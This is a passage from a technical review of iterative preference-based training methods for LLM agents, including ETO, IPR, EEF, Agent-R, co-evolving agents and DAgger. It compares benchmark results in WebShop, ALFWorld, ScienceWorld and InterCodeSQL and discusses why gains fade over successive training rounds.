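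*Watch Every Step!* checks the estimates in WebShop against an existing rule that extends the shop's reward formula to intermediate pages. For example, the rule scores a page of search results as high as the best product on it. The sampled values ranked pairs of actions in the same order as the rule at most 82% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Agreement was highest when the scorer was Llama-2-13B, which also did best in WebShop after cloning, and it rose with the number of samples. However, the check used a threshold of 0.35, which excluded closer pairs that the training threshold of 0.01 allows. The pairs that IPR trained on in WebShop may well have been less accurate.

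The scorer also stays the same while the agent improves. Its values measure how well the original cloned agent would do after an action, so a move that only the improved agent could exploit may get a low value.

Sampling makes IPR slower to train than ETO. To save time, the researchers collected 70,000 actions with their sampled values and trained a Llama-2-7B model to predict the value of a step. With this predictor instead of sampling, IPR scored 68.9 in WebShop, compared with 67.4 for ETO and 71.3 for IPR with sampling. The predictor also helped a Llama-3-8B agent, although its training data included none of that agent's actions. The agent scored 70.6 with the predictor, compared with 66.2 for ETO and 72.0 for IPR with sampling.

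### What each part of IPR's loss contributes

IPR adds three losses together with equal weight:

$$L = L_{\text{outcome-DPO}} + L_{\text{step-DPO}} + L_{\text{SFT}}.$$

The outcome loss is ETO's loss. The step loss has the same form but starts at step $t$, with the shared history as its prompt. The supervised loss is the cloning loss, applied to the winning trajectories.

The researchers removed each loss in turn, with Llama-2-7B as the base model. In the InterCodeSQL environment, the agent answers questions by querying a database, and the reward measures how much the records it retrieves overlap with the correct ones.

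| Training | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned agent | 60.2 | 54.9 | 67.2 |
| Full IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 74.7 |
| Without the outcome loss | 70.2 | 59.3 | 72.4 |
| Without the step loss | 66.4 | 58.0 | 70.2 |
| Without the supervised loss | 61.8 | 31.7 | 64.9 |

The step loss adds between 3.3 and 4.9 points, more than the outcome loss in every column. The outcome loss may matter less because it partly duplicates the step loss. If the agent errs at its first action, the step pair's only history is the instruction, so it is a whole-trajectory pair.

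Removing the supervised loss lowers scores the most. In InterCodeSQL, the score falls to 31.7, 23 points below the cloned agent that training started from. *Watch Every Step!* attributes this to DPO controlling only relative probabilities, while agent tasks have far more wrong actions than right ones. The imbalance should be worse in InterCodeSQL, where an action can be any database query, than in WebShop or ALFWorld, where the agent fills in a few fixed types of command.

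But ETO improved its agents without a supervised term in its rounds. One difference is that IPR's learning rate was 10 to 50 times as high as ETO's, so the supervised loss may be needed mainly to keep such fast training stable. This is untested, since nobody reran the table's last row at ETO's rate.

IPR's best round beat ETO's best round by 3.9 points in WebShop, 4.1 in InterCodeSQL, 1.7 on seen ALFWorld tasks, and 2.3 on unseen ones. The ALFWorld differences amount to two or three tasks each. The WebShop and InterCodeSQL results are more convincing because IPR also beat ETO with three other base models, by 2.3 to 5.8 points.

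### Useful steps in failed demonstrations

IPR uses the expert trajectory as its standard, which works only if the expert succeeds. In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (Lan, Bai and colleagues, 2025), the expert was GPT-4, which solved only about 35% of the WebShop training tasks. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards the failed demonstrations, and after several rounds about half of the tasks that GPT-4 had failed were still unsolved.

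Lan and colleagues noticed that the discarded demonstrations contained skills their small agent lacked. The agent tended to buy something from the first page of results even when nothing there fitted, but GPT-4 would click "Next" to see more products, then fail for some other reason. In another failed demonstration, GPT-3.5 opened a table lamp by mistake while shopping for a wall lamp, then went back to the search results. The small agent could solve this task from the beginning but couldn't recover when it started from the table lamp's page.

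Exploring Expert Failures (EEF) starts the agent from the beginning and from five evenly spaced points along each expert trajectory. If the agent fails from the beginning but succeeds from the first of these points, the expert's actions up to that point seem to have helped, so EEF adds them to the training data, followed by the agent's own successful ending. If the agent succeeds from one point but fails from the next, the expert probably did something harmful in between. EEF then looks for any successful path that passes through the later point and trains only on the actions after it, which teaches the agent to recover without teaching it the mistake.

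To stop easy tasks from dominating, EEF keeps at most one solution per task and one recovery per expert trajectory. When there are several, it takes the one with the fewest expert actions. It trains only with the supervised loss on the selected actions, without preference pairs.

EEF has the agent make only one attempt from each point, so its evidence about any one step is weaker than IPR's. An agent with a 50% chance of success from both the beginning and the first point will fail from the beginning and then succeed from the first point a quarter of the time, even if the expert's actions didn't help. Wrongly crediting those actions does less harm in EEF, though, because it trains only on paths that ended in success. The error adds some unnecessary expert actions to the data but never trains the agent to avoid a good action.

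The table shows success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The larger WebShop set has 11,338 expert trajectories, of which 4,106 succeeded, and the smaller one is a random quarter of it.

| Method | WebShop, large set | WebShop, small set | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on successful demonstrations | 46.4% | 39.6% | 61.0% |
| ETO | 42.0% | 37.8% | 57.5% |
| RFT, six attempts per task | 53.6% | 41.4% | 62.5% |
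| EEF with GPT-4 demonstrations | 58.4% | 46.8% | 68.5% |
| EEF, adding GPT-3.5 demonstrations | 62.0% | 50.0% | – |

The fairest comparison is between RFT with six attempts and EEF with GPT-4 demonstrations, since both make six attempts per task in each round. EEF leads by about 5 or 6 points in all three columns. The last row uses more demonstrations and nearly twice as many attempts. In a separate test with one round of training on the small set, RFT stayed below 40% even with eleven attempts per task, while EEF reached 40% with two. Finding new solutions seems to take far fewer attempts when the agent starts from an expert's intermediate state than when it starts over.

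ETO did worse here than plain training on successes, whereas Song and colleagues found the reverse. Lan and colleagues gave their own agents only win-or-loss feedback but still let ETO use the environment's rewards to build its pairs. They also made ScienceWorld harder by not letting agents teleport between rooms, though that change can't explain ETO's result in WebShop.

EEF and IPR both have to return the environment to a state in the middle of a trajectory, often many times. This is possible in a simulated shop but may not be on a live website, because an agent can't take back an order or a sent message to try the step again.

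### A second agent that produces near misses

Another approach keeps the trajectories whole and looks for failures that are closer to success. If a losing attempt gets almost everything right, the mistake should account for most of the difference between it and the winning one. Jung, Padhi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Co-Evolving Agents* that ETO's failures are often too crude to be informative. For example, an ETO agent scored 0.50 when asked for a machine-washable curtain of a certain size for under 60 dollars. It picked an early search result, chose the size and bought the curtain after four steps without checking whether it was washable.

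Jung and colleagues train a second agent, the failure agent, to produce failed attempts that earn higher rewards. It starts from the same cloned model as the main agent. Its preference pairs contain only failed attempts, from both agents, and the attempt with the higher reward is the preferred one. The failure agent therefore learns to get close to a solution without training on a complete one. On the curtain task, it compared several products and checked the washing instructions and price, but its final purchase was imperfect and scored 0.75.

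The main agent then trains on three kinds of pairs: an expert trajectory against one of the main agent's own failures, an expert trajectory against one from the failure agent, and a better failure against a worse one. Its loss includes a supervised term with a weight of 0.1. The two agents take turns training, for three rounds in WebShop and ScienceWorld and five in InterCodeSQL.

Jung and colleagues count a failure with a reward above 0.6 as a near miss. In ScienceWorld, near misses made up 14.1% of the failure agent's attempts, compared with 5.4% of ETO's. The gap was smaller in WebShop, at 25.0% compared with 22.7%, while lower-scoring failures made up 35.4% of the failure agent's attempts and 25.9% of ETO's. So in WebShop, the failure agent mainly added more failures of every sort, and its failures were also more varied than ETO's.

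| Base model and method | WebShop | ScienceWorld seen | ScienceWorld unseen | InterCodeSQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, ETO | 63.0 | 65.6 | 55.5 | 49.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, co-evolving agents | 66.7 | 69.7 | 62.0 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ETO | 65.7 | 58.6 | 55.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, co-evolving agents | 72.5 | 65.1 | 58.5 | 69.1 |

The gains range from 3.3 to 10.3 points. The second agent adds computation and data, which alone could explain an improvement. To test this, Jung and colleagues replaced the failure agent with a second agent trained the same way as ETO. The main agent then scored 62.8 in WebShop, about the same as ETO alone, so the gain seems to depend on what the second agent learns. The supervised term doesn't obviously explain the gain either, since weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 gave WebShop scores within 1.5 points of one another, all above ETO's.

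Near misses also carry a risk, because they resemble successes by design and that similarity should worsen the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues studied. Judging by the scores, displacement doesn't seem to have done serious harm here, but Jung and colleagues don't report the probabilities that would show whether it happened.

### Splicing a failed path to a correct one

An agent also needs to learn how to recover from a mistake. Whole-trajectory DPO does little to teach this, because it penalizes any sensible attempt to recover along with the rest of the failed trajectory.

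*Agent-R* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds training examples in which an agent goes wrong and then corrects itself. It starts with a tree search, which tries several actions at each point and follows them to the end of the task. This produces good and bad trajectories that share an opening and then diverge. The agent reads its own bad trajectory and picks out the first action it judges to be wrong. Agent-R cuts the trajectory there, inserts a short handwritten remark admitting the mistake, and attaches the good trajectory from the point where the two diverged. The supervised loss covers only the remark and the good actions. The bad actions stay in the text as history, so the agent sees the mistake without being trained to repeat it.

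The spliced path can be slightly inconsistent, because the good actions were right at the point where the two paths split, and the mistake may have changed the environment since then. Cutting at the first error limits this problem, because fewer bad actions come before the correction.

Yuan and colleagues ran three rounds with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They raised the reward a trajectory needed to count as good from 0.5 in the first round to 0.7 in the second and 1.0 in the third, because an agent early in training rarely finds a perfect solution. They also mixed in ordinary chat data to preserve general skills. In TextCraft, their third environment, the agent has to craft items from Minecraft recipes.

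| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 19.7 | 14.4 | 26.0 |
| ETO | 52.8 | 67.6 | 75.0 |
| Splice at the end of the failed path | 54.4 | 66.7 | 66.0 |
| Agent-R | 63.9 | 70.2 | 78.0 |

The third row is the most useful comparison for this question because it uses the same kind of data but lets the failed trajectory run to its end before the correction. Cutting at the first error instead added 9.5 points in WebShop, 3.6 in ScienceWorld and 12 in TextCraft. Agent-R leads ETO by 11.1 points in WebShop but by only about 3 in the other two, and TextCraft has just 100 test tasks.

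To test recovery, Yuan and colleagues took test attempts on which the untuned model had scored 0, cut each at a random step and had the trained agents continue from there. Agent-R scored 48.2 in WebShop, 48.8 in ScienceWorld and 43.2 in TextCraft, while ETO scored 35.8, 3.5 and 0. This test closely matches what Agent-R practises in training, so some advantage was to be expected. Even so, ETO's ScienceWorld score fell sharply, from 67.6 when it started fresh to 3.5 when it continued the untuned model's failed attempts.

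Agent-R relies on the agent's own judgement about where it went wrong, and Yuan and colleagues offer less evidence for that judgement than there is for IPR's step values. They found that the agent placed its first error earlier as training went on, with the average moving from 8–12 actions into the trajectory, depending on the environment, to 3–5 after two rounds. They interpret this as better error detection, but an agent that labelled actions as mistakes too readily would show the same trend, and they didn't compare the agent's choices with an independent record of the real mistakes.

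## Why collect new data each round?

After a round of training, the recorded attempts no longer reflect how the agent behaves. Suppose the shopping agent has learned to click "3pcs" before buying. The old pairs still penalise buying without that click, but the updated agent rarely does this, and the DPO gradient shrinks on pairs that the agent already ranks correctly. The agent also reaches pages it seldom saw before. For example, it might now open products further down the results and pick the wrong size, a mistake that only new attempts would reveal.

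In ETO, the agent's new attempts mostly supply the losing trajectories in the pairs, while the winning ones are largely the same expert trajectories in every round. A second round therefore teaches the agent about its new mistakes but shows it few new ways to succeed.

### DAgger's bound

Ross and colleagues give a formal reason to train on the learner's own states. Take a task of $T$ steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected total cost. If a cloned policy disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states that the expert visits, then

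$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon.$$

The square appears because the learner has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and after it may pay the full cost at every remaining step. On some problems the cost really does grow this fast. If the error rate is instead $\varepsilon$ in the states that the learner itself visits, the bound becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u T \varepsilon,$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With an error rate of 1% and 14 steps, about the length of a ScienceWorld demonstration, the extra cost is at most 1.96 in the first case and $0.14u$ in the second.

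DAgger achieves the second kind of bound, plus a small constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. The guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence, which may not be the last. It requires an expert who can label any state the learner reaches, and a learner that can imitate those labels. But $u$ is small only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. In the worst case, $u$ grows with $T$ and DAgger loses its advantage over cloning.

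The quadratic bound also matters less for agents with a single outcome reward, because they can lose at most 1 in total. Even with plain cloning, such an agent's chance of ever leaving a deterministic expert's path is at most $T\varepsilon$, so its expected loss is also at most $T\varepsilon$. Training on its own states then helps to the extent that it can recover from mistakes. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that, for a deterministic expert and the logarithmic loss that SFT uses, the distance between the learner's trajectories and the expert's has a bound that shrinks with more demonstrations and doesn't explicitly depend on $T$. So theory alone doesn't establish that cloning must fail on long tasks.

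There is some direct evidence that SFT on a teacher's trajectories alone falls short in practice. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to fix software bugs, with a 30-billion-parameter model as the teacher. The teacher labelled every state that came up and also took a share of the turns itself, which shrank as training went on. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports with tests, the 4B model resolved 27.3% of 466 tasks, against 22.9% after SFT on the teacher's successful trajectories, a difference of about 20 tasks. The 8B model gained 6.4 percentage points over SFT.

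Li and colleagues also measured how far the 4B student's action probabilities diverged from the teacher's in states the student reached by itself. With SFT, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With their version of DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. We would expect this pattern if demonstrations stop covering the states that the trained student reaches.

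Fresh states alone were not enough, though. When the student acted alone and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each token, the 4B model scored 23.4%, barely above SFT. Li and colleagues argue that a weak student soon gets lost, so the teacher gives feedback on attempts that are already hopeless.

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the student starts each trajectory and the expert takes over at a random turn. The expert sees the student's history but isn't told that another model wrote it. Li and colleagues tried a similar handover, and the 4B model scored 24.5%.

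ETO has no expert to consult about what to do on the page where the agent got stuck. It has only a finished demonstration that starts from the beginning of the task. DAgger's guarantee therefore doesn't carry over to ETO, although the argument about unfamiliar states still applies.

### What ideal repetition would do

Suppose each round solved its KL-regularised problem exactly. The optimal policy is then the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, as in the DPO derivation. Write $\pi_0$ for the agent before the first round. The first round gives $\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}$. Resetting the reference makes $\pi_1$ the starting point for the second, so $\pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_0\, e^{2r/\beta}$. After $k$ rounds,

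$$\pi_k(e \mid u) = \frac{1}{Z_k(u)}\, \pi_0(e \mid u)\, e^{\,k\,r(u,e)/\beta}.$$

After $k$ rounds, the policy is the one that a single round would produce with $\beta/k$ in place of $\beta$. Each round penalises only the distance from the previous agent, so the agent is held less closely to the first one every time. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) writes out the same steps for DPO with a different reward at each stage, so the rewards add up in the exponent.

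If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, each round multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, an agent that succeeds 20% of the time starts with odds of 0.25, and three rounds raise them to 0.68, 1.85 and then 5.02.

| Success rate at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 83% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 17% |
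| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the reference had stayed at the first agent, exact repetition would have returned the same 40% policy every time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyses a related case, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an online method that scores each attempt against others at the same task. With a fixed reference, GRPO's success rate converges to a level that is above the starting rate and depends on both that rate and the strength of the penalty.

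Ideal repetition also never makes the agent worse. If we treat $k/\beta$ as a continuous variable, expected reward rises with it at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the current policy. Variance can't be negative, so expected reward rises unless all attempts earn the same reward, in which case it stays constant. If real scores fall after a few rounds, the cause must be something this derivation leaves out.

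The formula leaves out much of what happens in real training. With ETO's $\beta$ of 0.1, one ideal round would raise a 20% success rate above 99.9%, but two real rounds in WebShop raised the share of perfect purchases by only 4.5 points. ETO makes a few passes over a limited number of pairs, so it doesn't solve the problem exactly, and its labels give the loss no finite target anyway. All tasks share one set of weights, so an update for one request changes behaviour on others, and the test requests weren't in the training data. ETO's pairs also contain expert trajectories, whereas the formula only reweights what the agent already does. Expert trajectories can help because they can teach the agent something it would almost never have tried.

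Sampling also departs from the ideal case, which is why several rounds could beat a single round with a smaller $\beta$ even though the ideal result is identical. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies training on one fixed batch of scored samples from the reference model. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, concentrating the trained policy on successes takes on the order of $1/p$ samples, and extra passes over the batch can't add successes it lacks. An agent with a 1% success rate needs about 100 attempts for one success. After three of the ideal rounds above, it needs about six. As long as the success rate doesn't start at zero, each round reduces the number of attempts the next round needs per success.

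*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) compared the two routes on models trained with a learned reward. In its experiments, resetting the reference did better than shrinking $\beta$ on the matching schedule, although both have the same ideal optimum. The resets led training to flatter regions, where small changes to the weights matter less and the learned reward was more accurate. That benefit may be smaller when an environment computes the reward by rule.

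### Where does the new information come from?

An agent that trains on its own output needs some signal from outside itself, which in ETO comes from the environment. A win-or-lose reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, and none if the result was certain beforehand, but the agent couldn't have produced that information on its own.

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested self-training without the outside signal in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*. They had OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters generate a billion tokens of text, continued pretraining on that text, and repeated this for three rounds. With empty prompts, the 7B model's average over six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to 58.6 and the 13B model's from 65.3 to 63.6. Neither using longer prompts from real documents nor selecting text by perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts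 it, produced a gain. The perplexity result is unsurprising because the model itself computes that measure.

Training on a billion tokens of ordinary curated text with the same settings raised the 7B average to 60.6 and left the 13B average unchanged, so the training settings can't explain the whole decline. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when self-improvement succeeds, the gains come from outside intelligence that people build into the data pipeline. Their experiment is quite different from agent training, since it involved no tasks or scores. The decline was also small, at most 2.2 points on average.

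Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*. They had a partly trained ALFWorld agent play 500 training games and sampled four candidate actions at each step. They then used two different methods to label one of the four as the preferred action, and trained a copy of the agent on each method's labels, with the same data and number of updates.

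One set of labels chose the most common of the agent's four candidates. The other set used two models that had learned from the environment: a world model that predicted the environment's reply to each candidate, and a critic that estimated the chance of success after that reply. The agent's success rate was 57.1% before this training, 56.9% after training on the majority labels, and 65.3% after training on the model-based labels. Only the labels that used information originally from the environment improved the agent's success rate.

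Majority labels hurt performance over a longer run. When Gao and colleagues added them to ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent started at 27.0% and finished at 17.2%, while the same training without them averaged 63.5%. The 17.2% comes from a single run, but the 46-point gap is well outside the spread they saw between runs of the ordinary method.

The environment can only score what the agent tries, and an agent that samples from its own policy mostly repeats what it already does. Self-Exploring Language Models (SELM), a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues, was an early attempt to build deliberate exploration into repeated DPO. Its loss included an extra term favouring responses that might earn a high reward but were unlike the data collected so far, so that the next round would test them. SELM was designed for chat models, where a bad guess produces one poor answer, whereas an agent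 that explores a bad first step may waste the whole attempt.

Exploration matters most in the bottom row of the table above. *STAPO* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) started from a Llama-3.1-8B model that earned no reward in WebShop. GiGPO, an online method that depends on outcome rewards, never raised the reward above zero. STAPO did, because it adds a second reward for actions that depend on the goal and the history, at steps where the agent's confidence is unusually high or low.

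*Depth Before Breadth* gets around the problem by starting training near the end of a successful reference trajectory, where even a weak agent sometimes finishes the task. Each time the agent succeeds reliably, the starting point moves a few steps earlier, until the agent can start from the beginning of the task. A second stage then trains the agent on states from its own exploration.

### Fresh data against old data

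An experiment to isolate the value of fresh data would fix the number of updates and vary only how often the current model generates new data. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this, though with mathematics and chat rather than agents. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how many updates passed before the model generating the responses received the latest weights. The first three columns give accuracy on mathematics problems in percent. The last gives the win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, as judged by GPT-4.

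| When the generating model is refreshed | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 |
| Never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 |
| Every 5 updates | – | – | – | 78.7 |
| Every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 |

Some refreshing helped a lot. In mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates did as well as refreshing after every update, given standard errors of 1 to 2 points on Math500 and more on the small AMC23 set. In chat, training was too unstable with a refresh every 100 updates under the settings Lanchantin and colleagues used, possibly because they had only 1,000 prompts and 32 updates covered all of them.

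Two differences between runs complicate the comparison. The chat runs lasted 1,500 updates each, but each score comes from the checkpoint with the highest reward on held-out prompts, so the number of updates behind each score can differ. Some runs also reset the reference model whenever they refreshed the generator, so part of the gain may come from the weaker restraint rather than from the data.

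ETO's rounds are long by this measure. A WebShop round has about 180 updates, based on at most 1,938 pairs, batches of 32 and three passes over the data. The step sizes differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that shorter rounds might improve ETO. They give less reason to expect a large benefit from collecting new data after every update.

Gao and colleagues provide related evidence for agents. They use a world model's predictions to help train the agent, and the world model normally keeps learning from the agent's latest attempts. When they froze the world model after its initial training, the agent reached 76.3% in ALFWorld and 38.7% in ScienceWorld, compared with 88.4% and 47.2% for the same variant with a world model that kept learning. In ScienceWorld, the frozen model's predictions got worse as the agent's behaviour changed. The frozen-model result comes from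 a single run in each environment, and the frozen model also had fewer updates, so outdated training data may not explain the full difference.

### Rounds and online reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning is the extreme case of refreshing the data, because it collects new data throughout training. The standard method is proximal policy optimization (PPO). A second model, the critic, estimates the future reward from each state. PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. It clips the change to limit the size of each update.

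Song and colleagues chose rounds of DPO because they considered online training of language agents unstable and inefficient, and their PPO baseline supported this view. It scored 64.2 in WebShop, slightly above cloning, but in ALFWorld it reached only 22.1% on seen tasks and 29.1% on unseen ones, down from 60.0% and 67.2% for the cloned agent it started from. More recent results look very different.

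| Paper | Starting model | Method | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, cloned | PPO | 22.1% seen, 29.1% unseen |
| Qi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | PPO | 80.4% |
| | | GRPO | 77.6% |
| | | GiGPO | 90.8% |
| | | STAPO | 96.9% |
| *Depth Before Breadth* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reverse-to-forward curriculum | 96.1% |
| Gao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | PPO, 160 episodes per iteration | 63.5% |
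| | | PPO, 256 episodes per iteration | 83.1% |
| | | PPO with world model | 87.5% |

The PPO and GRPO figures for Qwen2.5-7B come from the 2025 paper that introduced GiGPO, so the turnaround began before 2026. STAPO and the curriculum have now raised ALFWorld scores close to the maximum.

A shortage of successes can't explain the collapse, because Song and colleagues ran PPO on the cloned agent, which already solved most tasks. The untrained models do differ, with Qwen2.5-7B solving 14.8% of ALFWorld tasks and Llama-2-7B solving none. But a weak model can still improve a lot, since Qwen2.5-1.5B solves only 4.1% of tasks untrained and reached 54.4% with PPO and 92.2% with STAPO. Some part of the training itself must have improved, though newer models may also tolerate it better.

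The way methods judge an attempt has changed. GRPO drops the critic and compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt's advantage, the number that sets the direction and size of its update, is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, much like a tie in ETO. GiGPO also compares actions that different attempts took from the same state, which addresses the credit assignment problem without expert trajectories or replays. With the same base model, GiGPO raised ALFWorld success to 90.8%, from 77.6% with GRPO. STAPO builds on GiGPO's comparisons and concentrates its extra reward on the unusual steps.

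The amount of interaction also matters. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, increasing the episodes per iteration from 160 to 256 raised plain PPO's score from 63.5% to 83.1%. Three variants that apply PPO's clipping to whole actions or turns reached 86% to 87% with 160 episodes, but in ScienceWorld one of them diverged at every setting they tried and another ended well below plain PPO. Online training still needs careful tuning, and it has problems with instability and lost variety.

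Online training doesn't necessarily need far more exploration than training in rounds. After a shared warm-up, the smaller PPO budget was 24 iterations of 160 episodes, or 3,840 attempts, while ETO's single round in ALFWorld used 3,321. PPO collected its attempts from 24 successive versions of the agent, whereas ETO collected all of its attempts from one.

Training in rounds is still practical when the environment is slow, because all the attempts in a round can run in parallel and the trainer needn't wait for the longest one before every update. Collecting new data every few dozen updates might keep most of that convenience and most of the benefit of fresh data, as it did in mathematics. Song and colleagues trained the same cloned agent in rounds with ETO and online with PPO, and ETO scored more than 40 points higher in ALFWorld. STAPO, which trains online, reached 96.9% with a newer base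 model, so online training alone may not explain its lead over ETO's 72.4% on unseen tasks.

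## How many rounds help before performance falls?

Agents that train on preference pairs usually improve for one to four rounds. ETO's scores rose for two rounds in WebShop and ScienceWorld and later declined. In ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and after the second and third rounds the agent did worse than the cloned agent it started from. IPR, which adds step-level pairs and a supervised loss, improved for four rounds in WebShop and InterCodeSQL and for three in ALFWorld.

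Three later methods also have scores for each round, but each differs from ETO in ways that matter here. *ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The model writes each proof in one go, so it isn't an agent in the sense used here. The training pairs rank the model's own rewrites, and a replay buffer mixes in data from earlier rounds. The score is the average improvement over the original proof, using the best of 16 attempts for each theorem. Improvement means fewer steps (length), more independent subproofs (modularity) or fewer named lemmas (dependencies).

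*Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (Cao, Sathe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to ETO. Its agents solve problems by writing and running code. Its method, ProD, pairs each attempt with a successful GPT-4.1 trajectory on the same problem. ProD keeps the pair even when the agent's answer is right, but requires a wider gap between the two when the agent repeats itself or gets the answer wrong. It also adds a supervised loss on the GPT-4.1 trajectories.

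In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) trained a model without an expert or outside reward. Three copies of the model answered a question, read each other's answers and answered again. Training then favoured the responses that agreed with the majority.

| Method and test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
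|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, WebShop | 63.1 | rose | **67.4** | no gain | – | – |
| ETO, ScienceWorld | 67.4 | rose | **73.8** | no gain | – | – |
| ETO, ALFWorld | 60.0 | **68.6** | below start | below start | – | – |
| IPR, WebShop | 60.2 | 63.6 | 63.7 | 68.2 | **71.3** | 68.1 |
| IPR, InterCodeSQL | 54.9 | 56.6 | 58.2 | 59.2 | **61.3** | 57.9 |
| IPR, ALFWorld unseen | 67.2 | 68.7 | 70.2 | **74.7** | 73.5 | 71.4 |
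| ImProver 2, length | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.318 | **0.330** | 0.299 | – |
| ImProver 2, modularity | 0.007 | 0.062 | 0.134 | **0.143** | 0.096 | – |
| ImProver 2, dependencies | 0.056 | 0.137 | **0.206** | 0.165 | – | – |
| ProD, MATH | 55.5 | 58.6 | 61.2 | **62.1** | 61.0 | – |
| Debate training, mathematics | 37.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 | **51.8** | – | – |

The ETO rows combine Song and colleagues' description of their plotted curves with the scores they report on seen tasks. The ProD row is for Llama-3.2-3B. The debate row averages results from four models, each answering alone, on two sets of problems.

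Only ETO in ALFWorld ended below its starting score. Most of the others kept more than half of their gains after the peak, but IPR in InterCodeSQL lost 3.4 of the 6.4 points it had gained. Ahuja and colleagues' scores fell after two or three rounds, although they say their replay buffer allows steady improvement over many.

Gains also vary from round to round. IPR's second round in WebShop added only 0.1 points, but its third added 4.5. A developer who stopped after the second round because it added so little would have ended up 7.6 points below the eventual peak. In *Pioneer Agent* (2026), which describes a system that repeatedly fine-tunes small models, Qwen3-8B dropped from 91.7% to 87.8% on a question-answering benchmark after the first training run but later reached 93.3%.

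The first round can also produce gains that later rounds can't repeat. In the debate experiments, answers had to fit within 256 tokens. Training cut one model's share of unreadable answers from 13.8% to 0.6%, which left almost no room for later rounds to reduce it further.

In the longest run, Cho, Bonadiman and colleagues (2026) used ten rounds of DPO to train a small model to write hints for a larger, frozen one (*Supplement Generation Training for Enhancing Agentic Task Performance*). The average score was highest after round 5 and fluctuated after round 6.

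### Do the agents overfit to the same tasks?

Song and colleagues attribute the fall in performance to overfitting. ETO explores the same training tasks in every round and compares the attempts with the same expert trajectories, which limits the variety of its training pairs. The agent trains on each demonstration three times during cloning and up to three more times in each round, for a possible total of twelve by the end of the third round.

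This explanation is a conjecture. *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* gives the same explanation for IPR, but says only that the decline "might be attributed to overfitting". The researchers could have tested it by comparing rewards on training tasks and test tasks after each round. An agent that overfits keeps improving on the training tasks while getting worse on the test tasks. ETO already collects most of the data for this check, because round 3 begins with the agent from round 2 attempting the training tasks, but Song and colleagues don't report the rewards from those attempts.

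Cao and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that repeating fixed demonstrations can cause overfitting. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B to imitate GPT-4.1's trajectories, its MATH score peaked after two passes over the data and fell with further passes. But ProD then reused those trajectories in all four rounds, on the same model and benchmark, and the score rose in three of them. So reusing demonstrations doesn't by itself cause a decline in round 2 or 3, at least when the agent's own attempts are new each time and a supervised loss accompanies the pairs.

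*Pioneer Agent* gives a slightly different explanation. Its models typically improved for two to four iterations before getting worse, which it attributes to overfitting as later rounds concentrated on increasingly narrow and unusual sets of examples.

### Do they run out of useful pairs?

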